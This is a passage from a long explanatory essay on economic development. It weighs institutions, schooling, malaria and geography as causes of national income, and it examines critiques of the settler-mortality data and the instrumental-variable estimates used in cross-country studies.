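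Gennaioli and colleagues reply that studies of wages miss the returns to education for people who run businesses, because those returns arrive as profits. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that studies of local spillovers would have captured much of this effect, because they compare places that differ in the average schooling of everyone, including entrepreneurs.

Another possible answer, suggested by Glaeser and colleagues, is that the main benefit of an educated population is political, because "courts and legislatures replace guns". The evidence on wages and local spillovers cannot rule this out, since a political benefit would reach the whole country and would not show up in a comparison of towns within it. But this cannot explain why schooling also has a large coefficient across regions of the same country, where national politics is the same. Migration or local institutions probably account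 for some of that coefficient.

### Missionaries as an instrument for schooling

Separating the two effects properly requires an instrument for schooling as well as one for institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues' instruments for schooling are the number of Protestant missionaries per 10,000 people in the 1920s and primary enrolment in 1900. The missionaries opened schools because they wanted people to read the Bible. The instruments for institutions are settler mortality, capped at 250 per thousand, and population density in 1500. Institutions are measured by the World Bank's Rule of Law index, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5.

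The table gives estimated effects on the logarithm of income, with standard errors in brackets. An effect of 0.1 means income rises by about 10 percent, and an effect of 1 means it is multiplied by 2.7.

| Method, 62 former colonies | One more year of schooling | One more point of rule of law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.29 (0.04) | 0.32 (0.13) |
| Both instrumented | 0.22 (0.07) | 1.13 (0.36) |
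| Also holding latitude and continent constant | 0.07 (0.13) | 1.32 (0.39) |
| Also holding the colonial power constant | 0.19 (0.14) | 1.06 (0.37) |
| The same, by a method that copes better with weak instruments | 0.09 (0.24) | 1.46 (0.73) |

When institutions and schooling are both instrumented, the estimated effect of institutions grows and stays large. The effect of schooling shrinks and is not statistically significant in the last three rows. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret this as support for returns to schooling of 6 to 10 percent, with institutions as the fundamental cause of development.

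The schooling estimate is too imprecise to support such a strong conclusion. In the last row, allowing for chance, the effect of an extra year of schooling could be anywhere from a cut in income of about a third to a rise of over three quarters. That range includes both the wage-based figure and the large figure that the paper argues against. The instruments are also weak. With all the controls included, the first-stage F-statistics for both schooling and institutions are between 5 and 6, well below the usual threshold of 10.

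It is also doubtful that missionaries affected income only through schooling. They chose where to go, were treated differently in British and French colonies, and may have changed religious beliefs and encouraged democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties but argue that, among colonies with the same ruler, continent and institutions, much of the remaining variation in missionary numbers was accidental. Colombia had few missionaries largely because Conservatives dominated its politics until the 1930s, while Paraguay had 13 times as many per head. This example is only partly reassuring, because Conservative rule could have affected Colombia's economy in other ways.

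They also checked 24 countries where missions arrived after 1870. Those that later received more missionaries did not have significantly higher school enrolment in 1870, but they have more schooling today. With so few countries, the check could easily miss an earlier advantage. Their other argument is that any remaining bias probably exaggerates the benefits of schooling, because missionaries tended to help in other ways or to choose promising places.

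The other instrument for schooling, enrolment in 1900, partly reflects institutions, since it was higher in countries with more decentralised government. Settler mortality, the instrument for institutions, has the opposite problem. Before continent controls are added, it predicts present schooling even with missionaries and past enrolment held constant, as the argument about settlers' skills implies.

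Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the exercise for 670 regions in 48 former colonies, using the presence of a mission station around 1916 as the instrument, which is strong in this sample. The effect of a year of schooling falls from 0.28 to 0.19, and to 0.12 when they also control for which region contains the capital. This is better evidence that simple regressions overstate the effect of schooling, but the study has no good measure of regional institutions, so it cannot show what causes the rest of the apparent effect.

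### What happens to the vicious circle

If the human-capital account is right, link 1 weakens. Glaeser and colleagues argue that the range of institutions open to a society depends mainly on its people's skills and how well they cooperate. History and politics determine which of those institutions it ends up with, but the choice has only a secondary effect on output. Even if this is right, it does not settle how institutions divide income, on which the circle depends, and this research does not test link 2.

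The larger change is to link 4, because a dictator who wanted a richer country would break the circle by educating people, who would eventually get better institutions. Comparing each country with itself over time, Glaeser and colleagues found that an extra year of average schooling goes with a rise of about half a point in constraints on the executive over the next five years. However, they did not control for worldwide trends, and both schooling and democracy were spreading in this period. When Acemoglu and colleagues instrumented schooling and controlled for the historical sources of institutions, they found no significant effect of schooling on the rule of law.

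Elites may also keep people unschooled. Low human capital would then be one way they stay entrenched, and evidence that schooling drives growth would support the theory of entrenchment. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that some colonies built schools while others worked to hold most of their people back. In 1900 about 22 percent of children in Sri Lanka were in primary school, against 4 percent in India, apparently because reforms had given Sri Lanka's local authorities more control over education. Leaders' priorities also mattered. Argentina was well ahead of Chile in schooling, largely because of President Domingo Sarmiento's campaign for schools.

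If elites generally withheld schooling, countries with fewer limits on their rulers should have expanded it more slowly. Glaeser and colleagues find no sign of this over five-year periods, though noise in their scores could have obscured it, and several East Asian dictatorships did educate their people. A ruling group probably has less reason to educate people when its income comes from mines or plantations that need few skilled workers than when its profits depend on skilled workers.

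## The case for geography and disease

Whether a country has mines or plantations depends partly on its geology and climate. Economists who think geography matters most argue that it also lowers some countries' incomes directly, however well they are governed. Their best evidence concerns malaria. The best-known evidence against them is that, among the places Europeans colonised, those that were relatively rich in 1500 tend to be relatively poor today.

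### Three claims about geography

Gallup, Sachs and Mellinger (1999), in *Geography and Economic Development*, argue that climate and location have large effects on income today, through transport costs, disease and farm productivity. Exporters in a landlocked country, for example, must pay to move their goods through a neighbouring country to reach a port. If they are right, a hot, landlocked country would remain relatively poor even with excellent courts and strong limits on government power.

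Institutions can still matter on this view. Sachs (2012), replying to Acemoglu and Robinson, argues that adopting technology from abroad is a vital part of development, and that the institutions that help with this may differ from those that foster invention. He says authoritarian regimes can be quite good at adopting foreign technology.

The geographer Jared Diamond argues that geography gave some regions an early advantage in farming, as Galor (2014) summarises in *Roots of Comparative Development*. These regions had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and Eurasia's long east–west axis helped farming spread because crops travel well between places at the same latitude. Early farming fed people who did not have to grow food, and they developed writing, science and technology. This could explain why Europeans colonised the Americas and not the other way round. But it does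 not imply that geography still holds anyone back, because crops and knowledge can move.

A more modest claim is that geography matters only because it shaped institutions. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson rely on this claim, since settler mortality depended on disease. In *Tropics, Germs, and Crops* (2002), Easterly and Levine found no evidence that any of the three affected income except through institutions. They cite Burundi, which had lush farmland but an income of $200 a head, a third less than four decades earlier. Rodrik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

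So the dispute is about direct effects. Among countries with equally good institutions, are those with more disease or worse climates still poorer?

### Is malaria a cause of poverty or a result of it?

John McArthur and Sachs replied to the settler-mortality study in *Institutions and Geography* (2001). Using similar data but more countries, they found that institutions and health, measured by either malaria or life expectancy, were both strongly linked to income per head. They thought the earlier study's sample of former colonies was too small, and covered too narrow a range of geography, to show both links.

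Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria today is partly a result of poverty. The southern United States and southern Europe once had malaria and got rid of it as they grew richer. The same objection applies to life expectancy, probably more strongly. Acemoglu and colleagues also doubt that malaria could do so much economic damage, because adults have partial immunity.

Gundlach (2004), in *The Primacy of Institutions Reconsidered*, answers that immunity can come with serious harm. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, which is often fatal. By some estimates, up to 40 percent of people in tropical Africa carry the gene. Even at that rate, only about 4 percent of children would inherit two copies (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25), so the disease devastates many families but can hardly explain a whole continent's poverty. A better answer to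 the immunity argument is that malaria may do its economic damage by harming children before they develop immunity, or by deterring visitors and investors who lack it.

To deal with reverse causation, Sachs (2003), in *Institutions Don't Rule*, used an instrument for malaria. It is an index of how easily a region's main mosquito species could spread the disease, whether or not anyone there now has it. In simplified form, the index is

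a² × p^E ÷ (−ln p),

where a is the share of the mosquito's bites that are on people, p is its chance of surviving each day, and E is the number of days the parasite needs to mature inside it. The formula squares a because a mosquito must bite one person to pick up the parasite and another to pass it on. It must also survive E days in between, which is p^E, and the last term reflects how long it then goes on biting. Small differences matter a great deal. If the parasite needs ten days, raising daily survival from 80 to 90 percent multiplies the index by about seven.

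Sachs found that malaria had a large negative effect on income even with institutions held constant. Gundlach recounts that Rodrik and colleagues doubted that Sachs's malaria index was independent of economic conditions. Gundlach thinks it is, because it depends only on climate and mosquito biology.

### Why the tests disagree

Gundlach first reran Acemoglu and colleagues' 2001 regression on 62 former colonies and, like them, found no detectable effect of malaria. But he found a large negative effect when he dropped very small countries, the oil producer Gabon and countries with unreliable statistics. He also found one in the full sample when he replaced income per head in 1995 with output per working-age person in 1990. He then added instruments for malaria. He used settler mortality as the instrument for institutions in all these regressions.

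| Former colonies | Instrument for malaria | Effect of malaria | Effect of institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Mosquito index | Large and negative | Positive, but about a third smaller than before |
| 68 | Mosquito index | Large and negative | Not distinguishable from zero |
| 45 or 68 | Frost or humidity | Not distinguishable from zero | Not distinguishable from zero |

The results are unstable because the instruments are too similar. Settlers died where the climate suited malaria, so settler mortality predicts both institutions and malaria today. It predicts malaria better, with a first-stage F-statistic of 66.7, compared with 22.4 for expropriation risk, the measure of institutions. When Gundlach used an instrument for malaria but not for institutions, malaria seemed to matter and institutions mostly did not. He does not believe that result. He argues that the 2001 study did the reverse,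 using an instrument for institutions but not for malaria, so its failure to find an effect of malaria is not good evidence that there is none.

He also assumed a size for the effect of institutions and estimated only the effect of malaria. If the assumed effect is in the middle of the range he considers plausible, output per worker is 63 to 78 percent lower in a country where everyone is at risk of malaria than in one where nobody is. If it is at the top of that range, malaria has no detectable effect. In a joint version of *The Primacy of Institutions Reconsidered*, Kai Carstensen and Gundlach conclude that good institutions are probably necessary for sustained development but not sufficient.

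Newer statistical methods support a role for geography and disease. *Bayesian Model Averaging in Causal Instrumental Variable Models* (Steiner and Steel, 2025) reanalyses the data on 44 countries that Carstensen and Gundlach published in 2006. It averages over many combinations of instruments and finds no sign that any instrument affects income other than through governance or malaria. It estimates that each extra point on an index of governance multiplies income by about 2.3 (plausible range 1.8 to 3.0), and that going from no one at risk of malaria to everyone at risk cuts income by about 65 percent (45 to 78 percent). An earlier study of this kind, *Two-Stage Bayesian Model Averaging in Endogenous Variable Models* (2012), found support for institutions, geography and trade together.

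This is probably the best evidence for a direct effect, but the method cannot detect a flaw that all the instruments share. For example, the regression leaves out schooling, so if a malarial climate kept away settlers who would have opened schools, some of the apparent effect of malaria could be due to schooling. It could also be due to institutions that the governance index fails to capture. The sample of 44 countries is also very small for choosing among nine possible instruments. In Steiner and Steel's own simulations with 50 observations, the method almost never chose the right number of valid instruments, although its margins of error usually included the true effect.

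A direct effect of this size would still leave institutions a large role. In a 2000 draft of their settler-mortality paper, Acemoglu and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions. Gundlach calculates that, after a correction for measurement error, institutions could make the best-governed former colony about 23 times as rich as the worst-governed. The richest was about 60 times as rich as the poorest, and he concludes that institutions account for about a third of the gap. But the effects multiply, so a 23-fold difference from institutions leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else, which is close to the 2.9 that Steiner and Steel's malaria estimate implies.

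Malaria might also help explain why, in Johnson's newer regressions, African countries were still poorer than predicted from their institutions. Gundlach finds that differences between continents mostly disappear once he includes malaria. But the evidence for malaria weakens a lot when he allows sub-Saharan Africa to differ for other reasons, such as the slave trade. Because malaria is so concentrated in that region, cross-country data may never separate its effect from the effects of other regional differences.

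### What happened when people stopped dying so young

If disease keeps countries poor, better health should make them richer. Acemoglu and Johnson tested this in *Disease and Development* (2007). From the 1940s, penicillin, DDT and new vaccines cut death rates across the poor world, mostly thanks to discoveries made elsewhere. A new tuberculosis treatment, for example, could save more lives in countries where the disease had killed more people. Acemoglu and Johnson used each country's earlier death rates from particular diseases and the dates of the global breakthroughs to predict how far its mortality would fall, and used this prediction as an instrument for life expectancy.

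"Disease and Development" (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2007) found that a 1 percent rise in life expectancy increased the population by 1.7 to 2 percent. Total output grew much less, so there was no sign that income per head rose, probably because more people were sharing the same land and capital.

In *Disease and Development Revisited* (2014), David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink object that the countries whose health improved most were those sickest in 1940. If bad health in 1940 also slowed growth in later decades, these countries would have lagged anyway, and their gains in life expectancy would wrongly appear to be the cause in the regression. When Bloom and his co-authors controlled for initial health, they found that the improvements had raised incomes. Acemoglu and Johnson replied with data going back to 1900 and still found no benefit.

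The objection is reasonable but hard to test. Health improved most in the countries where it had been worst, so a regression cannot easily separate the effect of initial health from the effect of later improvement. The study also covers deaths from many diseases, while malaria may hurt an economy mainly by weakening people who survive it. I would not expect better child health to raise national income noticeably for twenty years or more. Still, if ending malaria could nearly triple a country's income, as the cross-country estimates suggest, it is surprising that such a large improvement in health had no clear effect on income.

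### The reversal of fortune

In *Reversal of Fortune*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) make a broader argument against geography that does not depend on malaria. They ask whether places that were rich before European colonisation are still rich.

Nobody recorded national incomes in 1500, so "Reversal of Fortune" uses two substitutes. One is urbanization, the share of people living in towns. Townspeople do not grow their own food, so large towns require surplus crops and a way to transport them. The other is population density, since land could support many people only if farming was productive. By these measures, Mexico, Peru and India were well ahead of the lands that became the United States, Canada and Australia.

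Among former colonies, the order of rich and poor places has reversed since 1500. On average, a place with 10 percentage points more of its population in towns in 1500 is about half as rich today, and a place with 10 percent more people per square kilometre in 1500 is about 4 percent poorer.

Population density is the weaker substitute for data on early income per head. When farming improved in a preindustrial society, the population often grew until most people were about as poor as before, so a dense society could have been productive without its people being well off. In *Ancestry and Long-Run Growth Reading Club*, the economist Bryan Caplan complains that researchers in this field never try to measure early income per head, and he doubts that everyone lived at subsistence. But the reversal is surprising even if density measures only technology and organisation.

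As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, fixed geography cannot explain why some places that were rich in 1500 are relatively poor today. Mexico, for example, has the same latitude and coastline as it did then. They argue instead that Europeans set up extractive institutions where there were many people to exploit, and better ones where they themselves settled in large numbers.

Defenders of the geography explanation could reply that the same climate can help in one century and hurt in another. For example, tropical land may have suited early farming, while heavy ploughs later favoured temperate land. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that most of the reversal came with industry in the nineteenth century, long after such farming methods had spread. This addresses the example of ploughs but not every version of the reply, since malaria or a long journey to the nearest port may harm a factory much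 more than a self-sufficient village.

Within countries, location seems to have lasting effects. LSE Business Review's *The population centres that Columbus found in 1492 persist as major cities* (2017) reports that pre-Columbian population centres in the Americas are still major cities. The advantages of a good site, or just the attraction of an existing town, can therefore outlast conquest. The reversal is a pattern between countries, whose national institutions differ.

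### Following people instead of places

The land that is now the United States was poor in 1500, but most Americans today descend from people who lived elsewhere. In *Persistence of Fortune*, Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014) tested whether the reversal holds when populations are compared by where their ancestors lived.

Chanda and colleagues gave each country an average of its ancestors' scores for 1500, weighted by their shares of the present population's ancestry. If 90 percent of a country's people descend from a place where a tenth of the population lived in towns, and the other 10 percent descend from local people who had no towns, the country scores 9 by ancestry and 0 by territory. For the United States, they trace 18.5 percent of the population in 2000 to people who lived in what is now the United Kingdom. They count a Mexican immigrant's ancestry as part Spanish, part indigenous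 and part African, in the same proportions as Mexico's population.

"Persistence of Fortune" (Chanda, Cook and Putterman, 2014) tests whether the former colonies that were more developed in 1500 are poorer today. It confirms this reversal using the urbanization and population density of each country's territory. The reversal disappears when the paper uses the same measures for the places where the ancestors of today's population lived, and countries whose people descend from more advanced societies tend to be richer. The paper also tries three other measures of early development: how long a society had farmed, how long it had had a state, and its technology in 1500. On these, territories show no clear reversal, and the link between ancestral development and present income is stronger than with urbanization or density. With latitude held constant, each extra thousand years of farming in the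 ancestral homelands goes with an income about 38 percent higher in 2009. This fits Diamond's account of early farming, provided that migrants carry its benefits with them.

The result fits poorly with both the geographic and the institutional accounts. If climate or location mattered most, the same places should have stayed ahead. If institutions mattered most, regardless of who lived under them, some populations from less developed societies should have overtaken others by adopting better rules. Chanda and colleagues find no important group of countries where this happened. They attribute the reversal to people from more advanced societies moving to thinly populated places and bringing their skills and ways of organising. Like Glaeser and his co-authors, they see human capital as more fundamental than institutions.

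They also looked at colonies that received few immigrants, where most people today descend from the earlier inhabitants. Among 37 such colonies, those that were more densely populated in 1500 are, if anything, slightly richer today. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a reversal as strong as the one among former colonies in general. This counts against the idea that Europeans extracted most where there were most people to exploit. It is weaker evidence against the idea that Europeans built better institutions where they settled, because the sample leaves out the places where many of them did.

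### How much the ancestry result can bear

Chanda and colleagues report that their findings hold when they drop the city states and the "neo-Europes" (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). But in their detailed results for the remaining 75 countries, ancestors' population density has no significant link with income in any of five regressions that control, one at a time, for latitude, climate, natural resources, colonial power and religion. The link between early farming and income loses significance only when they control for colonial power.

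Caplan finds the paper extremely convincing, but notes that persistence is strongest for some of the measures that are least informative about how successful a society was in 1500. A people could have farmed for millennia and still been poor by then. He considers technology in 1500 the most natural measure, and persistence holds up well on that measure.

The best reply from the institutions school is that people carry institutions with them, among other things, so tracing settlers' descendants also traces the institutions they demanded. Diamond makes a similar point in *Reversals of national fortune, and social science methodologies* (2014). He agrees that colonists brought "ingredients of wealth" with them, but he thinks there were many, only loosely connected. Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise institutions, and Chanda and colleagues emphasise social capital, roughly the trust and habits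 that help people cooperate.

The data do not clearly favour either human capital or institutions. In 64 countries that Chanda and colleagues compared, ancestors' years of farming account for 17 percent of the variation in schooling in 2010 and 11 percent of the variation in the quality of government, which slightly favours human capital. Each territory's population density in 1500 favours institutions, accounting for 23 percent of the variation in schooling and 41 percent of that in government quality.

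Ancestry also cannot explain differences between people who share it. North and South Koreans have the same ancestors. The people of Hong Kong and southern China mostly do too, yet Hong Kong became far richer under separate rule. Cases like these are the institutions school's strongest evidence on this point, because the people being compared share ancestry and live in roughly the same climate.

The ancestry figures also provide no evidence about genes, and they cannot compare groups within a country, because each country gets one score and one average income. A country might be rich because settlers arrived with useful skills, because they took the best land and kept the local population from power, or both. In the second case, the lasting effect is partly a result of conquest, which is much closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's account than the term "human capital" implies.

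Long-lasting poverty is weak evidence of entrenched institutions, which matters mainly for link 4 of the vicious circle. Malaria, or low skills that parents pass on to their children, can keep a country poor for centuries even if no elite is defending its privileges. To show that a ruling group is keeping a place poor, researchers need to observe the group, its power and the rules it protects.

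## Are the settler-mortality figures sound?

Most of the cross-country estimates described so far, including many by the critics, use the same list of settler death rates. Glaeser and his co-authors used it to argue for the role of schooling, and Gundlach for the role of malaria. David Albouy (2012), in a comment on "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development", counts over 20 published articles that rely on the list. He argues that much of it is wrong and that the researchers who used it may need to reconsider their conclusions.

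Random mistakes in the death rates would do limited harm. They would weaken mortality's measured links with institutions and with income in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two, which gives the effect of institutions, would become less precise but not systematically wrong. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more serious. If the death rates tended to be too high for countries that are poor today, mortality would seem to predict bad institutions and low income even if it had no real connection with either. Albouy argues that the list contains both kinds of mistake.

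### Borrowed death rates

Only 28 of the 64 countries have a death rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson gave the other 36 the rate of a place where they judged the diseases to be similar. Albouy sees a dilemma here. The list puts Malaysia at 17.7 deaths per thousand and neighbouring Indonesia at 170, which the authors explain by saying that disease can vary sharply over short distances. If it does, a neighbour's death rate is a poor guide. If it does not, then most of the gap between Malaysia and Indonesia must be an error. (According to Albouy, the historian Philip Curtin attributed the gap to a war in Indonesia.)

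The most striking case is Mali, where yellow fever killed 49 percent of a French expedition in two months in the 1870s. Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied this loss by six to get a yearly rate of 2,940 per thousand. Curtin had warned that such a figure was too high because survivors become immune. He thought the loss over a whole year would have been about the same as over the two months, which would make the rate about 490 per thousand.

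Two other rates from the same part of western Mali were used for six other countries. Niger was given 400, from 1880–83. Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda were given 280, from 1883–84, although Angola and Uganda are thousands of kilometres away. Albouy thinks Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson misread colonial place names. Curtin printed one table headed "Haut-Sénégal-Niger" and another with rates marked "French Soudan", and both names once covered Mali. Albouy's *Appendix for "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development"* (2008) shows that the two tables give almost the same figures for the five years they share (282, 225, 201, 222 and 117 in one, and 280, 225, 200, 221 and 116 in the other), so they evidently describe the same troops.

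In their 2012 reply, Acemoglu and colleagues say they used "French Soudan" for a large area reaching into central Africa, and that they had listed the countries they meant. This explains why Burkina Faso got the rate of 280, but not why three death rates from one small area should stand for three different sets of countries. They also say the dispute makes no difference, because changing Mali's rate to 280 leaves the first-stage slope at −0.59. But the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.24, which makes the relationship noticeably less certain.

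The rates for 16 Latin American countries depend on very few deaths. The historian Hector Gutierrez grouped the region's bishops by the temperature of their cities. Over ten years, 19 of about 83 bishops died, which gives yearly rates of 16.7 per thousand in the coolest group, 17.5 in the middle one and 32.8 in the hottest. With so few deaths, chance could explain the differences between the groups, as well as those between the bishops and Swedish men of similar age, who died at a rate of 18.3 per thousand.

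Acemoglu and colleagues rescaled the bishops' rates to match Mexico, where 71 of every thousand French soldiers died of disease during a campaign in 1862–63. They placed Mexico in the coolest group and multiplied the bishops' rates by 71 ÷ 16.7, or 4.25. But 71 is the toll for the whole campaign, and Albouy calculates a yearly rate of 61. The soldiers also spent much of their time in Veracruz, which is hot. If we compare 61 with the bishops' rate in hot cities, the multiplier falls to 1.86, and the rate for the coolest countries falls from 71 to about 31. The rate for the United States is 15, so Mexico would be about twice as deadly as the United States instead of nearly five times.

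Acemoglu and colleagues answer with three other ways of estimating Latin American mortality. For Peru, which they originally put at 71, the alternatives are:

- 56.5, if they match the bishops to soldiers in Jamaica instead of Mexico;
- 30.5, if they rely on what life insurers charged sailors posted to South America;
- 15, if they start from deaths at British naval stations and roughly double them, because soldiers in the Mediterranean died about twice as often as sailors there.

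With these figures, the first-stage slope is between −0.54 and −0.59, close to the original −0.61, as long as the regression has no other controls. The reply calls the alternative death rates similar, which is hard to accept when the highest is almost four times the lowest. The exercise shows that the basic result does not depend much on Latin America, but it also suggests that nobody knows how deadly the region was for settlers.

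Hong Kong is the clearest error. Its rate of 14.9 comes from a British force that fought near Beijing, 1,200 miles away, for 107 days. As a yearly rate that would be about 51. British soldiers in Hong Kong itself died at a rate of 285 between 1842 and 1845. Hong Kong later became rich, so the low figure fits the hypothesis better than the higher one would.

In *A Response to Albouy's "A Reexamination Based on Improved Settler Mortality Data"* (2005), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson acknowledged that the 14.9 was a rate per campaign and that new data suggested a significant revision for Hong Kong. In their 2012 reply, they nevertheless defended the original rate, citing an 1847 report by the army statistician A. M. Tulloch, although Albouy gives the same report as the source of the 285.

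### Soldiers in barracks and soldiers on campaign

Albouy's second complaint is that soldiers' death rates depended on whether they were on campaign or in barracks. Armies on campaign often had dirty water, bad food and little shelter, so more soldiers died of disease even when there was hardly any fighting. Curtin called this "one of the fundamental facts of military medical experience", and in his data campaign rates are between 66 and 2,000 percent higher than barracks rates. Disease killed 332 per thousand British troops campaigning in the Netherlands in 1809, a higher rate than Angola's, while rates in European barracks were usually below 25.

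Mixing the two kinds of rate matters more because they are spread unevenly between rich and poor countries. The United States and Canada have barracks rates of about 15 per thousand, while many poorer countries have campaign rates. Algeria's rate of 78.2 comes from the French conquest of the 1830s, and by the late 1860s the French army's death rate there had fallen to 15. Madagascar's rate of 536 comes from the French invasion of 1895, though a French garrison on an island just off its coast lost about 75 per thousand in 1880. For the Congo, the list uses the peak death rate among African forced labourers, 240, rather than the average of 100.

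Early settlers in North America also died at high rates. English colonists in Virginia died at a rate of about 283 per thousand between 1618 and 1624, mainly from dysentery and typhoid. At that rate, the United States would have ranked among the deadliest colonies on the list.

These examples support Albouy's claim that the errors favour the hypothesis. Countries whose rates come from campaigns or labourers tend to have lower incomes and less secure property, and chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern. Some of this pattern could be genuine, since an unhealthy country with few settlers would have had few peaceful barracks in which to count deaths. But then we cannot tell from the list how much of a high rate is due to the place and how much to the campaign.

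### What the corrections do to the first stage

The 64 countries share only 36 separate death rates, so they are not 64 independent observations. Albouy first adjusts for this, which raises the standard error of the original first-stage slope from 0.13 to 0.17. He then makes two corrections. One drops the 36 countries with borrowed rates, and the other keeps them but adds controls for whether a rate comes from soldiers on campaign or from African labourers.

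The table shows the slope of the expropriation risk score on the logarithm of settler mortality, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version of the data | No other controls | Latitude and continent held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Original 64 countries | −0.61 (0.17) | −0.35 (0.21) |
| Only the 28 countries with their own rates | −0.59 (0.19) | −0.22 (0.23) |
| All 64, with controls for campaigns and labourers | −0.45 (0.18) | −0.30 (0.23) |
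| Both corrections, 28 countries | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.14 (0.26) |
| Both corrections and newer data, 34 countries | −0.41 (0.20) | −0.19 (0.22) |

Dropping the borrowed rates hardly changes the slope when there are no other controls. When Albouy makes both corrections, the slope shrinks to −0.35, with a p-value of 0.12. If mortality had no connection with institutions, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 12 percent of the time. With latitude and continent held constant, the p-value is 0.60. The last row adds rates that Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson found later for places such as Australia and Hong Kong, and the p-value without other controls falls to 0.05.

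Losing more than half of the countries would make almost any relationship harder to detect, and a slope of −0.35 with a standard error of 0.22 is still compatible with the original −0.61. Albouy has therefore shown that the better-documented rates are too few and too noisy to establish that settler mortality was related to institutions, not that the two were unrelated. This also weakens the first stage's apparent support for link 4.

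### How a weak first stage removes the limits on the estimate

The estimated effect of institutions on income is β = δ/π, where δ is the slope of income on mortality and π is the first-stage slope. If π could be zero, the ratio could be any size. The usual margin of error, of about two standard errors either way, does not reflect this. Albouy therefore uses a method that Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published in 1949.

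The Anderson–Rubin method tests every possible value of β in turn. Suppose that β is the true effect. If we subtract β times the institutional score from the logarithm of income, what remains should have no relationship with settler mortality. In the data, its slope on mortality is

δ − β × π.

The method rejects a value of β if this slope is too far from zero to be due to chance. The remaining values make up the confidence set.

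When β is very large, the second term is much larger than the first, both in the slope and in its margin of error. The test then depends on whether π is clearly different from zero. With both of Albouy's corrections, π is −0.35 and its standard error is 0.22, a ratio of about 1.6, which is below the roughly 2 needed to pass the usual test. The method therefore cannot reject even an enormous effect, whether positive or negative.

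In this case the estimated effect is 1.02, close to the original 0.94, but the confidence set contains every number below −1.82 and every number above 0.36. The data are therefore compatible with an extra point of safety multiplying income by 1.4 or more, and also with it cutting income by 84 percent or more. When Albouy also holds latitude constant, the set contains every real number.

The first of these sets does exclude zero. Testing whether β is zero is in effect a test of whether mortality predicts income at all, and it still does. But mortality could predict income through something other than institutions, and even perfectly accurate death rates could not rule that out.

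Acemoglu and colleagues say that large negative effects make no economic sense, so a set like this one supports a positive effect. This is reasonable, because hardly anyone thinks that safer property makes a country drastically poorer. But the size of the effect remains almost unknown. Some of Albouy's corrected estimates are close to 2, which would imply that if property were as safe in Mexico as in the United States, Mexico would be more than 40 times as rich as its neighbour. Even the original data give an unbounded set when latitude and continent are both held constant.

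### The authors' reply

Acemoglu and colleagues object most strongly to discarding more than half of their sample. They say that doctors, armies and insurers published a great deal about where Europeans died, and that this evidence mostly agrees with the rates they borrowed from other countries. For example, they assigned Australia New Zealand's rate, and Tulloch's figures for Australia itself are almost identical. They assigned Haiti and the Dominican Republic Jamaica's rate, which life insurance records support. They admit that some of the evidence for West and Central Africa is less exact.

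They therefore rerun the regression without the 11 contested countries in that region. The first-stage slope is −0.66, slightly steeper than the original, and the confidence set for the effect of institutions runs from 0.62 to 1.62. This seems a fairer test than dropping all 36 countries, because a borrowed rate with outside support is still informative. Holding latitude and continent constant makes the result much less precise, with a confidence set from 0.45 to 20.44. The sample still includes the doubtful rates for Hong Kong and Latin America.

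Acemoglu and colleagues also find that Albouy's result for the 28 countries depends heavily on Gambia. Gambia has one of the highest death rates on the list, 1,470, and a very good score for safety from expropriation, 8.77, compared with an African average of 5.88. They doubt the score because Gambia had coups in 1981 and 1994, and because Senegal scored much lower even while the two countries were joined in a confederation. Without Gambia, the slope for the remaining 27 countries is −0.74, with a standard error of only 0.15.

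A result that changes this much when one country is dropped is fragile, which counts against Albouy's corrections. But dropping a country because its score looks wrong is also risky. Glaeser and his co-authors had found scores just as odd for Iran, Libya and Syria, and nobody has checked every country on the list as closely as Gambia. A better reason to doubt the Gambia observation is that its death rate comes from a yellow fever epidemic in 1825–26.

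In their reply, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that soldiers on most colonial campaigns lived much as they did at other times, and that moving could even protect them by taking them away from infected mosquitoes and fouled water. They cite the British expedition to Magdala in Ethiopia in 1868, which lost few men to disease, and conclude that campaigns did not differ systematically from other periods. The examples are real, but the conclusion goes against Curtin, whose figures both sides use.

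They have a stronger case about how Albouy classified particular countries. He counted New Zealand's rate as a barracks rate, although British troops were fighting Māori there at the time. He did the same for Hong Kong, although its rate comes from the China Field Force. Reclassifying these two changes the first-stage slope for all 64 countries from −0.45 to −0.52, and a longer list of changes brings it to −0.60. Albouy says he gets similar results when he treats Hong Kong's rate as a campaign rate and converts it to a yearly one, so New Zealand probably matters more. If two reclassifications can undo almost half of Albouy's correction, it is not a reliable measure of how much campaigns distort the data.

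### The cap of 250 deaths per thousand

The most important part of the reply is a cap on the mortality rates. In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), an earlier version of the reply, Acemoglu and colleagues agree that extremely high rates are a concern. They therefore lower every rate above 250 per thousand to 250, Tulloch's estimate of average mortality among European soldiers in West Africa between 1792 and 1840. The cap changes only African rates.

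The first-stage slope for the 64 countries then becomes −0.94, with a standard error of 0.18. The slope is steeper partly because the cap squeezes the death rates into a narrower range. The F-statistic, adjusted for shared rates, is a better sign of the first stage's strength, and it rises from about 12 to 28. The estimated effect of institutions on income falls slightly, from 0.93 to 0.82.

The cap makes sense if extra danger stopped mattering to settlers beyond some point, and if the countries above the cap really were the deadliest and the rates below it are roughly right. The first condition is plausible, since few families would move to a place where a quarter of the newcomers died each year. If both conditions hold, the cap removes a lot of error and little information. For instance, it removes most of the disagreement over Mali, because rates of 2,940, 400 and 280 all become 250. The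 exact level of the cap makes little difference, as caps of 150, 280 and 350 give similar results.

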